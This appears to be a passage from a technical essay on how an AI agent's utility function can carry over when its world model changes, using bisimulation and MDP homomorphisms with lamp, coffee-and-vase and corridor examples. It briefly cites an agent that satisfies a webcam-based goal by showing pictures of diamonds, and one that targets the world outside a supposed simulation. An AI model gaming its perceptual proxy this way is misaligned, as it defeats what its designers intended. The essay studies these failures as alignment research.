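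The value theorem holds for the copied reward, but it doesn't show that this reward expresses the original goal. Any other map that respects transitions would also meet the reward condition with its own copied reward, so the condition rules out none of these maps. A separate tolerance for reward errors, as in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021), doesn't help, because copying makes the reward error zero however badly f matches the two models.

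For example, suppose an old model contains a lamp that switches between on and off at every step, and the utility is 1 whenever the lamp is on. The new model adds a clock that alternates between even and odd ticks, and its lamp has a 1/1,000 chance at each step of getting stuck for good. The sensible map, which sends each new state to the state of its lamp, fails the exact test because a lit lamp in the old model has no chance of staying lit. The map that sends even ticks to "on" and odd ticks to "off" passes. Copying the utility along that map gives the agent a utility of 1 on every even tick, whether or not the lamp is lit.

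*Good ontologies induce commutative diagrams* makes this objection to a proposal for translating an AI's model into a human one. The translation could "simulate" a world that is easy for humans to predict but unrelated to the actual one. The post suggests choosing a translation that improves human predictions of the actual world. In the lamp example, a light sensor would reveal the clock map's error as soon as the lamp stuck.

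The problem is worse if f need not be onto. For example, the old model may have a "task complete" state that no action can leave. The map that sends every new state to "task complete" then respects all transitions, and the copied reward makes every new state as good as a finished task.

*Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) notes that we can define a homomorphic quotient from the map alone, without first giving the abstract model its own rewards, provided that merged state-action pairs agree. This condition can fail when the map goes from a more detailed old model to a simpler new one. For example, a bonus for running with left wear rules out the engineer's two-state model. When the new model is the more detailed one, each new state inherits a number from the old model, so there is no disagreement to detect.

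### What the quotient for one task discards

Another option is to reduce the old model by bisimulation first, while it has rewards, and then look for a match to the smaller quotient, which contains only what the current reward requires.

Suppose a robot has to deliver coffee. The direct route always succeeds, but taking it breaks a vase if the vase is still intact. The detour succeeds with probability 1/2 per attempt and never damages the vase. After delivery, neither action changes anything. Every step taken after delivery gives a reward of 1, and γ = 0.9.

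There are four states, since the coffee may or may not be delivered and the vase may be intact or broken. The reward and the chance of delivery don't depend on the vase, so states that differ only in the vase are bisimilar. The quotient has two states, "waiting" and "delivered". In "waiting", the direct route has value 0.9 · 10 = 9 and always taking the detour has value about 8.2, so the optimal policy lifted from the quotient breaks the vase.

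Suppose we add a penalty of 1 for every step taken while the vase is broken. In the original model, a robot that starts with an intact vase gets 0 from the direct route and still about 8.2 from the detour, so the detour is better. The quotient can't express the new reward, because "delivered" would need a reward of 1 with an intact vase and 0 with a broken one.

For a single fixed task, the method is meant to discard details. In an example from *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019), a bisimulation keeps the locations and dirtiness of the dishes in a room and ignores the wallpaper. Abstractions learned for one reward can also be useful for others. *Reward-Predictive Clustering* (2022) reports faster learning on test tasks whose transitions and rewards both differ from those of the training task. But this depends on whether the old task also needed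 the distinctions that the new tasks need, and the old reward can't guarantee that.

### Observations as labels

We can avoid the circularity by changing the second premise. If both models predict the same observations, we can test a relation by comparing observations instead of rewards.

Wolfe and Barto (2006), in *Decision Tree Methods for Finding Reusable MDP Homomorphisms*, remove the reward from an MDP and give each state-action pair an output y(s, a), such as the robot's location. The reward equation for a homomorphism then becomes

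y′(f(s), g_s(a)) = y(s, a).

If the reward is a function r of the output, applying r to both sides gives the ordinary reward equation. The same map therefore works for every reward that depends only on the output.

One example is a counter with the actions "add 1" and "subtract 1", where the output is the third binary digit from the right. The higher digits have no effect on this output, so eight states are enough. Four are enough if states can also match with the two actions swapped. For example, 0 and 3 merge because counting up from either gives the same outputs as counting down from the other. The four-state model can represent any reward that depends only on the third digit, but not a reward for reaching the number 5, because it merges 5 with other numbers, such as 6.

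Wolfe and Barto tested their method on a 10-bit counter whose output was its third and fourth digits. An agent faced ten tasks in a row, each rewarding a particular setting of these digits. They compared the method with a version of UTree, which groups states by value and had to build a new model for each task. Peak performance was similar. Wolfe and Barto's reusable model had four or five more states, but its performance dipped at the start of only the first three or four tasks. In one of 100 runs, the model grew to 80 states instead of the optimal 16, because the method tries to predict every digit it has included, even one it included by mistake.

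Wolfe and Barto's *Defining Object Types and Options Using MDP Homomorphisms* applies the approach across models by running partition refinement on several at once, starting from their outputs. Two models have the same reduced form when their states end up in the same blocks of the partition. Neither model needs a reward. The paper uses this test to decide whether two objects are of the same type. The answer depends on the output, so two objects may be of the same type for tasks about position but not for tasks about colour.

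However, the outputs must have the same meaning in both models. De Blanc likewise assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay fixed, and leaves open what to do when someone replaces them.

### Which utilities carry over

A utility that depends only on observations, whether the current one or the whole sequence, can be stated in both models without a map. As shown for hidden states, its expected value under any policy based on past actions and observations is the same from two bisimilar starting states. This holds even without discounting. For example, the probability that the sensor never shows a fault is the same from both states under any such policy.

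A utility function on an old model's states carries over to a new model if it gives bisimilar states the same number. Each new state that is bisimilar to an old state gets that state's utility. If several old states qualify, the choice doesn't matter because they all have the same utility. This method doesn't assign a utility to new states that have no bisimilar old state.

Utilities that distinguish bisimilar states do not carry over. Examples are utilities that depend on the number of identical lamps in a workshop, or on a vase's state when no observation ever reveals it. The ε-transducer would also drop the vase's state.

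De Blanc considers it unsatisfactory to define an agent's goals by its percepts, because its builders care about the environment and percepts are only a proxy for it. The article *Ontology identification problem*, on the AI alignment website Arbital, gives the example of an agent that wants to see diamonds through its webcam. The agent could have the webcam show pictures of diamonds instead of making real ones.

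Bisimulation with observations as labels partly answers this objection, because it compares what would follow every possible action as well as the current picture. A webcam may show the same picture whether it faces a diamond or a photograph of one, but the two states aren't bisimilar if the agent can turn the camera or scratch the object. A utility can therefore treat them differently. Only a deception that no available action could expose would go undetected. The programmer must still specify the utility in terms of the consequences of actions, which is harder than rewarding a picture.

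### Features and families of goals

We can label each state-action pair with a vector of features x(s, a), such as whether the coffee has arrived and whether the vase is intact, instead of a single reward. If two states are bisimilar for this vector, they are bisimilar for every reward computed from it, by the same argument as for outputs. In the coffee example, all four states now remain separate, so we can still express the later penalty for a broken vase.

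This also works for distances. Let d_x be the bisimulation metric with ‖x(s, a) − x(t, a)‖ in place of the reward difference. If a reward function r changes by at most L times the distance between feature vectors, then the optimal values for r satisfy

|V∗(s) − V∗(t)| ≤ L · d_x(s, t).

The proof is the earlier one by value iteration, with d_x multiplied by L.

States that match on each feature separately can still differ in value when the reward depends on the features jointly. Suppose s leads either to coffee with an intact vase or to no coffee with a broken vase, each with probability 1/2, while t leads either to coffee with a broken vase or to no coffee with an intact one, also with probability 1/2 each. The states are bisimilar for coffee alone and for the vase alone, but a reward of 1 for coffee with an intact vase has probability 1/2 from s and 0 from t.

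Vector labels can make the quotient much larger. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (2021) describes the same trade-off for learned representations: those trained to reconstruct the whole input are reusable but may store distracting details. Translating values to a new model also requires already knowing how to compute "the vase is intact" from that model's states. If the new model has only particles, defining that feature is most of the translation.

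Families of goals are a systematic way to choose features. Hansen-Estruch, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Bisimulation Makes Analogies in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, use a reward of 1 when an action leads to a goal state g and 0 otherwise. They claim that their representation is sufficient for any reward that depends only on the state. The reason is easiest to see if we keep the rewards for all goals at once. If entering state u pays r(u), the expected reward is

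R(s, a) = Σ_u P(u | s, a) r(u),

and P(u | s, a) is the expected reward for the goal u. Every such reward is therefore a weighted sum of goal rewards. But two states agree on all goal rewards only if each action gives them the same probability of reaching every individual state. In the coffee example, no states merge except those that are already identical in every consequence, namely none. Keeping every goal thus gives up most of the compression, and to compare two models we would also need to know which goals correspond.

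Their relation groups state-goal pairs instead of single states, so that an agent can treat cutting a carrot and cutting a radish as the same task. Under a policy that walks straight to the goal, going from cell 1 to cell 3 of a corridor takes two moves, and so does going from cell 2 to cell 4. If the task ends at the goal, the on-policy distance between these two pairs is therefore zero. The distance is useful for reusing a skill, but it doesn't determine which cell somebody wants the agent to reach. The method did better than other self-supervised methods on simulated manipulation tasks.

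Actions can also serve as labels. In *Learning Transferable Skills using Goal-Conditioned Bisimulation*, Abbasfar, Azimmohseni and Rohban (2026) compare state-goal pairs by the actions recorded in the data instead of rewards. They train on reward-free data from a single maze layout and report that the resulting skills transfer to unseen layouts better than those of existing offline goal-conditioned methods. They assume deterministic transitions, and a planner or higher-level controller still has to combine the skills to reach a goal in the new maze.

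*Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (Rudolph, Chuck and colleagues, 2024) replaces the reward condition with a label ψ(s) for what the agent can control. The labels of two successive states must contain as much information about the action taken between them as the states do. In the coffee example, ψ must include the vase. If the vase was intact before the coffee arrived, only its condition afterwards shows whether the robot took the direct route or the detour.

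The smallest such label would leave out the weather, which the robot's actions don't affect. A bonus for dry weather wouldn't change the best policy, but a bonus for carrying an umbrella in the rain would, and a model without weather can't represent that bonus. Action labels remove the need for a reward, but a model built from the smallest label can't represent goals that combine things the robot controls with things it doesn't.

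### Two corridors with observations

To see what observations add, we return to the corridors of four and five cells, this time without the rewards at the right end. The agent sees "left end", "middle" or "right end", and its actions are left and right. We set the label difference to 0 if two cells look the same and 1 if they don't, and keep γ = 0.9.

No cell in the short corridor is exactly bisimilar to a cell in the long one. Bisimilar cells would need the same number of moves to see the left end and the same number to see the right end, but these two numbers add up to 3 in the short corridor and 4 in the long one.

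The distance between two cells is the largest discounted number of steps on which the labels differ, over all sequences of moves.

| Cell in the five-cell corridor | To cell 1 of four | To cell 2 | To cell 3 | To cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.84 | 5.65 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 5.26 | 4.26 | 5.16 | 10 |
| 3 | 5.74 | 4.74 | 4.74 | 5.74 |
| 4 | 10 | 5.16 | 4.26 | 5.26 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 5.65 | 3.84 |

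The nearest match sends ends to ends, cell 2 to cell 2 and cell 4 to cell 3. The middle cell of the long corridor is equally far from both inner cells of the short corridor. If we match it with cell 3, a move right takes the agent in the short corridor to the right end, while the other agent still sees "middle". Alternating left and right then repeats the difference every second step, for a total of 0.9/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 4.74. Matching it with cell 2 gives the same result with left and right exchanged. De Blanc's procedure searches for probabilistic maps in both directions, so that each model can be used to predict the other's transitions and observations. It also sends ends to ends, and it divides the middle cell about equally between the two inner cells.

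A utility of 1 for standing at the right end carries over as expected. A utility that counts cells from the left, with values 0, 1, 2 and 3, becomes 0, 1, x, 2 and 3, where the metric doesn't determine whether x is 1 or 2.

The goal itself is ambiguous. Cell 2 of the short corridor is both one move from the left end and two moves from the right end. In the long corridor, the first description fits cell 2 and the second fits cell 3. Either description would give a meaningful goal in both models. If the programmer only assigned utility 1 to "cell 2", they have not chosen between the descriptions, and no property of the old model shows which one they intended.

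### What a guarantee would require

The theorems guarantee almost nothing about the matching in the corridors, although it looks right. Its largest distance is 4.74, so the bound on what an optimal policy can lose after transfer is 20 · 4.74, or about 95, but no policy can lose more than 10. For corridors that differ in length by one cell, the bound falls below 10 only when the shorter one has at least 47 cells.

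For a useful guarantee about a transferred utility, several conditions have to hold together:

- We know which actions correspond. If the labels said only "end" and "middle", and actions could change names, we could reverse a corridor without violating any condition, and a goal at the right end would move to the left.
- Both models predict the same observations, and the utility is a function of them.
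- Both models are accurate. A small distance between two models doesn't show that either is close to the world. *Using Forwards-Backwards Models to Approximate MDP Homomorphisms* (2022) proves that its construction gives a homomorphism only if its models make no prediction errors.
- The utility discounts the future, with the same γ in both models. Otherwise a small distance can hide an eventual failure.
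- The distance is small compared with 1 − γ.

Utilities that depend on observation sequences do not need discounting when the two models are exactly bisimilar, but agents rarely replace their model with one that is exactly bisimilar to it.

### Replies to the search for a map

Some commenters in the forum thread *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc* doubt that anyone should be looking for such a procedure yet. One argues that changing ontologies raises so many hard philosophical problems that specific algorithms are premature. De Blanc concedes much of this in his paper, where he calls his method ad hoc and intractable for large ontologies and aims only to start the discussion. Another commenter asks why he measures errors by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which depends on the order of the two distributions. His total includes errors in both directions,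 so it doesn't depend on which model comes first, but that doesn't justify the choice of divergence.

Arbital's article argues that the problem goes beyond finding a matching. Its example is an agent meant to make diamonds, which its programmers define as carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. If the agent can only consider worlds made of classical atoms, evidence of quantum physics won't lead it to redefine carbon. Its simplest remaining explanation is that a giant computer made of atoms is simulating quantum physics, so it will try to make diamonds in the world outside the simulation. The clock map fails in a similar way, because it fits the old model perfectly but no longer matches what the programmer meant.

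An agent that has found the right particles still has to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. A map that sends both carbon-12 and carbon-14 to the old state "carbon" gives them equal utility. Arbital treats this as a question of value, like the question of how much to care about chimpanzees once we understand which parts of their minds resemble ours. The transition test can't settle it, because rewards copied through the map always match the old ones.

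A commenter on the article argues that the problem is an artifact of the diamond example, because nobody expects to specify values by writing a model of the world by hand and pointing to the valuable parts. An agent that learned from its perceptions what "programmer" means could use the same method after a change in physics, and its beliefs about what the word refers to would probably adjust automatically. The commenter still accepts that getting agents to care about things in the real world is a real problem.

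This reply works best for concepts that the agent's perceptions still determine, because learning from perceptions replaces a hand-made map between states with shared observations. It is less convincing for distinctions that never came up in the old evidence. If the examples of diamonds never mention isotopes, they are compatible with both counting carbon-14 and excluding it, so the learner's choice depends on its assumptions about how to generalise. The article suggests asking the programmers in such cases, but the agent must then be able to identify them in its new model.
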